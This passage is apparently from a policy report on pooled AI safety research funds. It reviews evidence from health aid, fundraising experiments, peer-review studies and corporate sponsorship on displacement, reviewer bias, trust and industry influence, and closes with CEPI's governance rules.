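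For every extra dollar of health aid to a government, its own health spending fell by between $0.43 and $1.14, depending on the statistical model. Aid to non-governmental bodies was associated with a rise in government health spending. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), co-written by two members of the original team, puts the reduction at $0.46 (95% confidence interval $0.24 to $0.67). An earlier study by Farag and colleagues found a smaller reduction of $0.14 in low-income countries.

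It is hard to tell what caused these reductions. Aid may lead governments to spend less, but governments that spend little on health may also attract more aid, or a third factor may affect both. David Roodman raised these possibilities in a post for the Center for Global Development soon after the study appeared. Lu and colleagues had used past values of their variables to try to isolate changes in aid that current spending could not have caused. This works less well if governments' spending habits persist, because a ministry that has kept its health budget low for a decade may have attracted aid for most of that decade.

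Roodman could not properly test his doubts until January 2012, when the institute behind the study shared its data and code with him, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). *The Lancet* published his critical letter that September, more than two years after the original paper.

Meanwhile Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid had reanalysed the same data and concluded that outliers and questionable figures drove the result. They withdrew their paper within two months. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) explain in *Retraction* that they had reported using fixed effects, which here meant comparing each country with itself over time, but a table of results came from a regression without them. When they ran the model they had described, they found an effect about as large as the one they had disputed. Before the retraction, Roodman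 had advised readers of the Center for Global Development not to trust either side's conclusions, though he thought the original study was better.

The retraction removed one objection to the original finding but did not settle whether aid caused governments to spend less. *Public financing, external assistance and household health payments* notes that other researchers, including Ooms and colleagues, also contested the finding. Murray and colleagues replied that later studies had failed to model how foreign and domestic money affect each other over time. More recently, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* again linked aid that passes through government budgets to lower government health spending. Aid therefore seems likely to displace some government health spending on average, but how much is uncertain.

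The average also hides large differences between countries. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), Batniji and Bendavid accepted that displacement was real but pointed out that some governments had kept their health spending steady or raised it as aid increased. They suspected that the design of the aid mattered. Governments may be more likely to cut their own spending if aid is unrestricted or pays for something they already funded, and less likely if it extends an existing programme.

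They also questioned whether displacement is necessarily bad, since a government might move the money from clinics to clean water. They cited a study that found displaced aid did no worse than aid that stayed in its intended sector, judged by economic growth, infant mortality and spending in sectors that help the poor.

### What applies to research funding

If the Alignment Project's government host had responded to OpenAI's money as the average government did to health aid, the £5.6 million would have added about £3 million, or roughly seven average projects. The confidence interval gives a range of four to nine projects. This is only an illustration, because health ministries can plan around aid that arrives every year, whereas the Institute received one grant from one company, late in a funding round.

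The findings about design are probably more useful than the average. OpenAI's money paid for more projects in an existing programme, a kind of support that Batniji and Bendavid thought governments were less likely to offset. The contrast between aid to governments and aid to other bodies also suggests that a company may add more by paying research teams directly, as partners in a joint call do, than by giving money to a ministry. A ministry in a joint call could still reduce its own share when a company joins.

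Researchers who study health aid mostly look at whether the government receiving the money cuts its own spending. In a research pool, other contributors may also cut back, as may a university that had planned to support the project from its own funds. A study of the host alone would miss both kinds of cuts.

Murray and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether governments restore their own spending when aid falls. If they don't, a company that joins a research fund for two years and then leaves could reduce total spending in the long run.

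Health researchers at least had figures for many countries over 12 years. Two AI safety pools with three funding rounds between them can't support a similar analysis, however good the data. Disclosure could still answer much of the question for individual contributions. The most useful records would be:

- what each contributor paid, when it committed the money, and how much was cash
- what each contributor spent on other outside safety research before and after joining, including through related foundations
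- how many projects the host planned to fund before each contribution, and with how much money
- what happened to shortlisted proposals that the pool turned down

The Institute's plans would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI's money funded additional projects. If the Institute had budgeted for 48 projects before OpenAI committed its money and then funded 60, the first row of the table is about right. If it had already secured money for 60, OpenAI's contribution replaced somebody else's. The Institute presumably has draft budgets that would show which happened, and it could publish the totals without revealing any reviewer's opinion.

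Tracking the rejected teams could show whether the research itself depended on the pool. Teams that narrowly missed a grant were probably similar to those that narrowly won one. If most of these rejected teams did the research anyway with another funder's money, the pool's grants to the narrow winners probably made little difference to what researchers studied.

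## Experiments on matching, panels and mixed sponsorship

Two pools are too few for statistical analysis, but researchers have run controlled experiments on several things that pools do. For example, they randomly assign people to receive a letter that mentions a matching gift or one that doesn't, then compare how the two groups respond. None of the experiments below involved an AI safety fund, and most used small donors, medical researchers or people answering online surveys.

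### Whether one gift draws in another

The largest of these experiments, Karlan and List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), tested matching grants in letters to 50,083 people who had already given to an American civil-liberties charity. A third of them got an ordinary appeal. The rest got the same letter with an offer from another member to match their gifts at $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar.

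| | No match | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 16,687 | 11,133 | 11,134 | 11,129 |
| People who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Gifts per letter | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Match paid per letter | None | $0.94 | $2.05 | $2.81 |
| Extra gifts per dollar of match | None | 13 cents | 10 cents | 4 cents |

Offering a match raised the amount given per letter by 19% on average, mainly because more people gave; the typical gift hardly changed. The match ratio made no clear difference, although fundraising consultants had long advised that richer matches work better. This fits poorly with the theory of cost-sharing, in which a funder wants a bigger programme when it pays a smaller share of the cost. Moving from a 1:1 to a 3:1 match halves what a donor pays for each dollar the charity receives, yet donors gave the same amount. They may have taken the offer as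 a sign that the charity was credible or the moment important, and a 1:1 match can signal this as well as a 3:1 match.

The last row of the table, calculated from the published results, helps show how much of the money is additional. If the matching donor would have given the money anyway, only the extra gifts are new, and they come to at most 13 cents per matching dollar. The match itself is also new if the donor would otherwise have kept the money.

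The effect also differed sharply with state politics. The match raised gifts per letter by 55% in states that George W. Bush won in 2004, but had almost no effect in the other states. A match may also only bring gifts forward. Karlan and List cite an experiment by Stephan Meier in which a 50% match made Zurich students more likely to give at the time, but students who had been offered a match later gave less than the control group.

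A founding contributor to a pool usually provides what fundraisers call seed money, putting its money in first and hoping that others follow, rather than offering a match. Rondeau and List (2006) compared the two approaches in 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. According to Karlan and List, seed money worked well and a 1:1 match less well. Both raised more than an ordinary letter, but the estimates were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. In an earlier experiment, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) found that more seed money sharply increased both the number of donors and the size of their gifts.

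Some projects are useless below a minimum size, so each donor may hold back for fear that the others will too. In theory, seed money might help because an early commitment reduces the sum still needed and can make it worthwhile for others to give. The Alignment Project's fund nearly doubled within seven months of opening, which fits this theory. But there is no control group, and the later contributors might have joined anyway.

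*Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* combines data from a fundraising website with two experiments on students in San Diego. It reports that learning about other people's gifts can make people give less late in a campaign. A full list of contributors might therefore put off the last funder to be asked, although an institution deciding on £5 million will presumably consider more than the list.

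These results are a weak guide to a pool with ten institutional contributors. Karlan and List excluded anyone who had previously given more than $1,000, and among the rest the match worked better for people whose past gifts were below the median of $35. So the effect was already weakening at sums far smaller than any contribution to a pool.

Experiments on small donors may also overstate the value of seed money because they involve so many givers. When 50,000 people are asked for about $45 each, no single gift visibly changes the total, so people give mostly for the warm glow and have little reason to give less when others contribute. In a pool of ten institutions, each contributor can see what its money adds, so crowding out can be stronger. On the other hand, a first contribution from a ministry that has checked the programme carefully gives other institutions more information than a line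 in a letter gives a small donor.

The matching result is probably most useful for choosing the ratio of a matching pledge. Organisations that receive matching pledges through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process then look for other donors. If those donors are individuals, a 1:1 pledge may work as well as a more generous one.

### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

The theory of vetoes predicts that a coalition will pass over bold proposals because a member objects to them. Experiments on peer review suggest that reviewers may score such proposals lower even when reviewing alone.

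For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases to 142 researchers, who each scored about 15 of them from 1 to 10. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities. To measure novelty, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

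The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, slightly more than one standard deviation, after adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic and features such as the proposal's length. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

Researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals, so this part of the experiment is a careful correlational analysis. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals might really have had worse prospects. The estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the adjustments needed details available only for applicants from the host university.

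This set-up most resembles the first stage of the Alignment Project, where the UK AI Security Institute's own researchers made the decisions. If a novelty penalty operated there, pooling didn't cause it, and a lone philanthropy that relied on expert reviewers would have had the same problem. The Institute may have weakened the penalty by making innovation one of its five criteria, whereas the medical evaluators were asked to rate only a proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research.

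The random assignment does firmly support one finding about expertise, that evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Specialists seem to notice more flaws. A host's researchers might therefore be hardest on proposals in their own speciality, which runs against the worry that the Institute would favour its own interests. But that worry is mainly about reviewers who know who is applying. Boudreau and colleagues point to a study of the US National Institutes of Health, where committees meet openly and know the applicants' names. It found that proposals citing a committee member were more likely to win.

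Reviewers in a coalition also know what the other reviewers think, which these evaluators did not. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this knowledge in two competitions at a medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. One competition offered prizes of $1,000 or less, and the other offered grants of up to $50,000. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers, and could then change the original score. The researchers had invented the other reviewers' scores and varied them at random.

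Evaluators who saw lower scores cut their own by an average of 0.76 points, on scales that ran to eight or nine, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Evaluators who saw low scores also wrote more about the proposal's substance and often looked for weaknesses they had missed. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses.

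The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. In the first competition, an evaluator who had given a 7 could see only lower scores, and one who had given a 2 could see only higher ones, so the full-sample result partly reflects differences between generous and harsh evaluators. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the changes were −0.63 and +0.56, and the difference in size is well within the margin of error. The difference is larger, at −0.91 and +0.51, when the same evaluators are compared across several proposals, but that sample is smaller. The researchers also didn't measure how risky the proposals were, so the link to conservatism is an inference.

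The evidence is much clearer that seeing other reviewers' scores changes who wins. Lane and colleagues looked separately at the 160 cases where the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 40 of these cases and raised them in 14. Using the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

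A coalition's review could have the same effect. Funders who score proposals separately, as the Alignment Project's could, are in much the same position as Lane's evaluators if they see one another's scores before settling their own. The pressure may be greater in a coalition, because Lane's evaluators saw anonymous scores, whereas a programme manager may know that a low score came from the contributor who supplies a fifth of the budget.

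A coalition's mix of backgrounds could help it recognise innovative research. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 354 evaluators judged 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm, and concludes that differences in expertise help organisations recognise innovations.

### Letting one reviewer rescue a proposal

If averaging and discussion work against unusual ideas, a fund could let a single enthusiastic reviewer save a proposal. There seems to be no published experiment in which a funder used such a rule on some proposals and averaged scores on others. The closest study is *Choose Your Moments* by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023). They argue that agencies look too conservative partly because they rank proposals by average score, and novel ideas rarely get high marks from everyone. They gave a large sample of active researchers a choice experiment, a survey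 in which people pick between options that differ in several ways. This method can show whether scientists would back a proposal that divides its reviewers, but not whether research funded that way turns out well.

Lane's results suggest that a fund that wants champions to rescue proposals should record their scores before reviewers confer. Suppose three reviewers score a proposal at 8, 4 and 4, and the fund rescues anything that gets an 8. If the reviewers then see one another's scores, the 8 drops to 7.24, by the full-sample average, and the proposal no longer qualifies. A lone critic who gives a 3 while two colleagues give 8s would rise only to 3.45. Even if enthusiasts and critics shift by equal amounts, as the middling scores suggest they might, sharing scores reduces the disagreement that a rescue rule is meant to use. The S-process only partly records scores before discussion, since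 its recommenders can revise their curves afterward.

A pool could run the missing experiment itself by taking all the proposals with one very high score and a mediocre average, funding a random half of them, and following both groups for several years. The lottery would make the groups comparable, and it would cost no more than funding the same number of proposals without one. With perhaps 20 proposals the results would be rough, but several funds could combine theirs.

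### Whether partners make a company's money more trusted

An AI company may hope that a government or charity in the same coalition will lend it credibility. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar idea by describing a planned study to American adults recruited online and varying who would carry it out. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. The researchers tried all 15 combinations on 526 people for a study of trans fats, and again on 627 people for one of genetically modified grain. People rated on a seven-point scale how fairly they thought the partners would conduct the research.

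| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Company and government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Company and non-profit | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| Company and university | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Company and all three others | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The three others without the company | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Each of these averages comes from only 26 to 44 people, so small differences mean little. Across all the combinations, including the company lowered the rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the non-profit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, less than half as much as the company lowered it. Including the government agency made no difference to perceived fairness, but it did make people more willing to act on the trans-fat findings.

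Besley and colleagues found that each partner brought its own reputation, good or bad, and found no sign that partners cancelled the distrust of the company. The company's rating rose by about 0.9 when it had all three partners, but in both experiments the three partners were rated higher without it. So if a company is keen to join a pool and a charity is reluctant to have it, both might be right about their own interests.

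In a third experiment, 222 people described a partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Of those who read about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problematic partner, and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. The researchers had chosen Kellogg's because people in an earlier test liked it better than similar companies, so a less popular company might have drawn more criticism.

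These results may not fully apply to AI safety. The non-profit was a campaign group, and a foundation whose money came from technology shares might add less trust. The partners also did the research themselves, whereas companies in the AI safety pools mostly give money or computing time and other people do the research. That should look better, but the experiments didn't test it, or safeguards such as an independent board.

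Doctors are perhaps a better comparison for the specialists who read safety research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American physicians summaries of trials of three invented drugs, varying each trial's quality and stated funder (a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or none). The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that the doctors recognised the better trials but, when quality was equal, found company-funded results less credible and were less willing to act on them. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding, so some may have been more suspicious than they would be at work.

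Other trials have not found the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* compared three versions of trial summaries and found no evidence that disclosure greatly changed general practitioners' confidence in the conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists said they were wary of the industry, but they judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic about equally reliable whether or not its summary disclosed company funding. Experts therefore seem to distrust company money in some settings but not consistently. None of these trials tested a company and a public body paying together, so Besley and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here on mixed sponsorship.

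There also seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied who paid for AI research and measured trust in the results. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative panel of American adults and found that they viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Company funding may therefore further reduce trust in AI scientists, or it may change little because people already assume it. ANU College of Business and Economics describes an American study in which information about scientists' financial motives reduced trust in science. It links the result to technology companies' funding of universities, but the finding concerns science in general.

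If company money reduces trust, the structure of a pool determines how many grantees are affected. Every grantee has to disclose company funding when all the money goes into one account, but some teams can avoid this when funders pay for projects separately. The Alignment Project's Tübingen grantees, for example, can name a government department as their funder. Readers may not notice the distinction, and a survey that showed people both descriptions could test this cheaply.

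## Studies of company sponsorship and what developers gain from contributing

Some evidence supports doctors who distrust company-funded trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated by Lundh and colleagues in 2017, reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, these ratios would imply about 64 favourable results and 67 favourable conclusions per 100 sponsored studies. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

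The usual signs of a weak study don't explain this gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups of studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and sponsored studies were better at blinding (hiding who is getting which treatment). Companies may mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would produce some favourable results without any bias. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

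The choice of comparison may also matter. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be well run without testing the drug against a competitor's.

In a pooled fund, the company pays a host, which then chooses outside researchers, so there should be less bias than when a company tests its own drug. Some figures from medicine are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92.1% of trials with only industry money favoured the sponsor, compared with 80.1% of trials that combined industry money with other funding. The other funders may have restrained the sponsor, or they may have joined trials whose outcome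 was harder to predict.

### Choosing the questions

Sponsors can also influence research by choosing its topics. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this influence across several fields. The University of Sydney (2018) reports that 19 of them showed companies favouring questions about things they could sell. Seven others drew on internal industry documents describing strategies to steer whole fields towards topics that supported the industry's legal and policy positions. Fabbri found in a separate study that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned physical inactivity and only 10% concerned highly processed food.

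Fair review of individual proposals can't correct this, because reviewers only see the proposals that a call attracts. Suppose that users' misuse of AI models and developers' design mistakes are equally important subjects, but a fund's call draws 80 proposals on misuse and 20 on design. Unbiased reviewers who fund the best tenth of each would choose eight projects on misuse and two on design. The fund would favor misuse even though the reviewers could defend every decision and no contributor used a veto.

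A company can also change the balance of evidence by choosing whom to support. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that suit it. Suppose ten laboratories use a method that finds harm in 80% of studies and ten use one that finds it in 20%. If each publishes one study, half of the 20 studies report harm. If a company pays the second group to publish twice as much, only 12 of 30 do, although nobody has changed a result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) argues that anyone trying to limit industry's influence should give more attention to such subtle strategies.

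Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe "industrial distraction", which means paying for sound research into other causes of a problem. They accuse social media companies of doing this by emphasising users' behaviour over the design of platforms.

Standards of proof can also differ between studies of benefits and studies of harms. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. Later collaborations on the 2020 American election used stricter corrections for testing many outcomes at once, so an apparent 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have counted under the looser standard. The corrections were reasonable in themselves, but applying them only to possible harms makes a product look safer.

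The AI Safety Fund's founding companies had this kind of influence because they chose its main theme before anyone applied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers by leading AI companies and universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and that research gaps remained in areas such as healthcare, finance, addictive features and copyright. None of the 21 pooled grants compared earlier is mainly about any of those four subjects. This is weak evidence that companies steered the grants, because a government institute worried about dangerous AI would probably have chosen alignment without their encouragement.

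### Gifts and what charities tell regulators

Company gifts can affect policy without affecting research. American agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments. An agency might discount a bank's complaint about a mortgage rule but take it more seriously if a housing charity agrees. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether donations make such agreement more likely.

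They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by corporate foundations. The sample included 892 large companies and about 11,000 charities that had commented at least once. The chance that a given company and charity commented on the same rule in a given year was 0.175%. It rose by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%, if the company had donated to the charity that year or the year before. This estimate compares each pair with itself over time, so the tendency of drug companies and health charities to care about the same rules can't explain it. The increase was 46% after the researchers also allowed for yearly changes in how active each company and charity was.

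After a company donated to an organisation, their comments were also more alike, by 6% of a standard deviation, though this was only marginally significant. When a company's recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation. This could mean that the company influenced the rule, or only that the agency paid more attention to its arguments.

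Bertrand and colleagues offer two main explanations. Under the "comments-for-sale" view, charities change what they say in return for money. Under the "comments facilitation" view, companies find charities that already agree with them and help them afford to speak. The timing of donations is evidence against shared interests alone as the explanation, because donations made just after the comments did not predict joint commenting in the strictest test. But a company might still give just when an issue arises on which it and the charity agree.

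Some cases fit the first view well. In 2014 the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, filed comments that repeated a power company's lobbying materials word for word. The company had doubled its donations that year. Even under the second view, a regulator who doesn't know about the money will misread the charity's decision to comment.

Most corporate giving is probably not politically motivated. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of it may be, so a donation alone is poor evidence of a political purpose. The AI safety pools keep most amounts secret but announce their contributors, which makes it harder to mislead officials about who is paying. *Hall of Mirrors* also found that donations had less effect on whether research-oriented charities commented, though that result was marginally significant at best.

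### Company money in AI research

AI academics were taking money from technology companies long before the pools existed. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. So had 19 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate training, 32 of those 33 had ties to a large technology company.

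These figures are uncertain because another 118 professors had not published enough information to show whether they had taken company money. If none of them had, the 52% would fall to 29%. The four universities are also unusually prestigious, and the data end in 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that companies set out to distort research, and they think most academics are well-intentioned. When colleagues told them that peer review would prevent any bias, they replied that it has not done so in medicine.

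Newer studies cover more papers but measure different things. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for funders in the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, instead counted authors who worked for companies, and found at least one on more than a third of language-processing papers in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas also classed 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

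Research on social media gives the best recent evidence on whether company ties are associated with particular topics. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, collaboration or employment. Readers could have learned of such ties from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered.

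Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the idea of industrial distraction, but Bak-Coleman and West's team could not tell whether company support had changed scientists' interests or gone to scientists who already had those interests. By the team's measure, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of support.

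A pool could reduce that concentration, since researchers compete for its money and no company chooses who receives it. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) accepts that companies may fund an area of research if they protect academic freedom, but similarly recommends that they give to organisations instead of named researchers. The Alignment Project comes fairly close to this, at least for contributors that don't choose projects themselves.

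Grantees of pooled funds still need to disclose who funded them when they later advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a prominent article on AI policy because five of its 17 authors did not disclose their company affiliations in it. An Alignment Project grantee who advises on regulation could avoid such criticism by naming the contributors, but only if the host says whose money paid for the grant.

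### What the contributions cost and how people cite them

The companies' contributions are tiny relative to their size. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the Alignment Project's £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant was about $9 for every $1 million of that valuation. Annual revenue is a fairer comparison, because a company can't spend its valuation, but a grant of that size would still be less than a thousandth of annual revenue for any company with revenue above $7.5 billion.

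The same grant made up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, so a contribution that is tiny for a company can matter a great deal to the host. Comparing the grant with OpenAI's spending on its own safety research would also help. When OpenAI announced the grant, it said it invested heavily in such research but gave no figure.

British ministers used the contributions to promote confidence in AI. The UK government announced them as the AI Impact Summit in India closed, and said that progress on alignment would support the adoption of AI. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, called OpenAI's and Microsoft's support "invaluable". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said trust was one of the biggest barriers to adoption and that alignment research tackled it "head-on". The government therefore gained from the companies' names as well as their money, since it wanted to show that Britain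 led the field and that AI was safe enough to use.

OpenAI's announcement was mostly about the value of independent research. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund came closer to using their contributions politically in 2023, when they linked the fund to their pledge at the White House. No company seems to have cited its contribution as a reason for lighter regulation in a policy paper or testimony, although a company could make that argument in a private meeting and leave no public record. Journalists see a connection between companies' generosity and their public standing. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) describes the pledge in the context of Anthropic's coming stock market listing and growing public hostility to AI.

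### Whether modest sums buy standing

Critics worry that a company can buy a reputation for responsibility for little money, even if no one interferes with the grants. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost a company £1 billion, and its contribution to a research fund makes the rule one percentage point less likely to pass. The contribution is worth £10 million to the company, nearly twice what OpenAI paid. The public might lose overall, even if every project in the fund were excellent.

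A partial precedent is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study good practice. Abdalla and Abdalla quote a critic who thought the presence of universities and charities ended up "serving a legitimating function" for the companies. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the partnership after finding no sign that it had changed its member companies' attitudes. But the partnership was mainly a membership body, whereas the Alignment Project pays for research that can be useful whatever its funders' attitudes.

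Defenders of the Alignment Project can reply that contributors had no say in which projects won. This is largely persuasive for OpenAI, which joined late, but not for every contributor, since funders could score full applications. The reply also doesn't address the concern that companies gain standing by contributing. A company with no influence over the grants could gain more standing than one that had picked them, because its gift would look more generous.

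Another reply to the critics is that researchers would have less money without the companies. This is true to the extent that the companies' contributions add to what other funders would have given, and it may be a sufficient reply for a team that would otherwise have no grant. The Tübingen team, for example, can look for flaws in how companies test their models. If its findings led to stricter rules, the fund would have made regulation more likely, and the critics would have to count that effect too.

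Defenders also argue that public association creates expectations that others can enforce. Once OpenAI has said that independent research is essential, journalists and members of parliament can ask why it stopped paying for it, or why it ignored a grantee's warning. Quinn's article already applied some of this pressure by comparing the company's contribution with its wealth. So far the expectations are too vague to enforce. OpenAI promised only one grant, and since the Institute never explained the missing second round, critics had nobody in particular to blame. A published promise of several years' funding, or of model access for grantees, would give critics something definite to check.

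The two views predict different behaviour in several areas that researchers could study.

| What to examine | If contributions mainly buy standing | If they mainly support research |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies give shortly before decisions on AI rules | Companies give when a fund needs money for good proposals |
| Lobbying | Companies cite their gifts when they oppose rules | Companies rarely mention their gifts to regulators |
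| Unwelcome findings | Companies stop giving after a grantee embarrasses them | Companies keep giving |
| Grantees' policy positions | Grantees move towards the companies' views after a grant | Grantees' views stay much the same |
| Publicity | Companies give less if the host won't name them | Companies give the same amount |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A company that cares about safety may also tell regulators about its gifts, and one that cares only about its reputation may keep giving after a bad finding because stopping would look worse. Officials' reactions would be easier to test. Researchers could show civil servants the same company submission on a proposed rule, with or without a note about the company's contribution to a safety fund, and ask how much weight they would give the submission.

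Repeating the *Hall of Mirrors* study for AI would take many more gifts than two pools can supply, so researchers would have to include companies' other grants to universities and charities. American corporate foundations must list grants above $5,000 on public tax forms. Companies don't have to do this for gifts they make directly, so Bertrand and colleagues had to leave those gifts out.

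## Case histories: CEPI and other pooled funds in global health and development

The AI safety pools are too young to show how a coalition of funders fares over a decade, but global health has older pools. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah virus. Companies rarely develop these vaccines with their own money, because most of the people who need them are poor and nobody knows when the next outbreak will come.

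The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the health charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded CEPI after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It launched at Davos in January 2017 with money from governments and philanthropies (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, *Finding equipoise*, 2020). CEPI calls its contributors investors, although they get no financial return. They pay into a general fund, and CEPI chooses the projects.

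### Who controls CEPI

CEPI's first, interim board included representatives of industry and non-governmental organisations alongside the founders and governments, according to CEPI (2016). The current board has 12 voting members under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025). Three represent governments or international organisations that contribute, one represents foundations and other non-profit contributors, and eight serve as individuals. The board elects those eight from people nominated by one of its committees.

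Most decisions need a simple majority of the members attending, so the four investors can't block a project if everyone attends. Borrowing money, merging with another organisation or removing a board member takes nine of the 12 votes, so the four investors can block these decisions if they vote together.

Contributors have more power over the largest investments. An executive and investment committee can approve investments of up to $50 million, according to CEPI (2026). For any single investment above $100 million, the board needs prior approval from the Investors Council, whose members are the contributors to the general fund.

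CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) requires two majorities to approve a large investment: more than half of the votes, and votes from contributors who supply more than half of the money. Contributions for the current five-year period count in full, and earlier ones count at half. Suppose a philanthropy gave $100 million in the last period and has promised another $100 million for this one. Two first-time contributors, a ministry and a small foundation, have promised $100 million and $40 million. The philanthropy's weight is $150 million, just over half of the $290 million total, so no large investment can pass without it. It still needs one of the other two to agree to reach a majority of votes.

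A dominant contributor therefore gets a veto, but only over the biggest decisions. The $100 million threshold is 4% of the $2.5 billion CEPI is now trying to raise. In a fund the size of the Alignment Project, 4% would be about £1.1 million. That is slightly more than the largest grant its applicants could normally request, so contributors to such a fund would hardly ever vote on a project.

Contributors must also keep paying to keep their votes. A contributor whose agreement expires can normally observe the council for six months but not vote, and its representative on the board loses the seat unless the contributor signs a new agreement within three months. By contrast, Amazon and Meta have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board without appearing among the AI Safety Fund's supporters.

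These rules also encourage flexible money, because a donor that pays only for one named project, and nothing into the general fund, gets no seat on the council. But neither the articles nor the council's terms set a minimum share for flexible money. The terms also allow private conversations between CEPI and each investor, including any that an investor has written into its own funding agreement. In the theory of common agency, separate dealings of this kind are how a manager ends up answering to several principals again.

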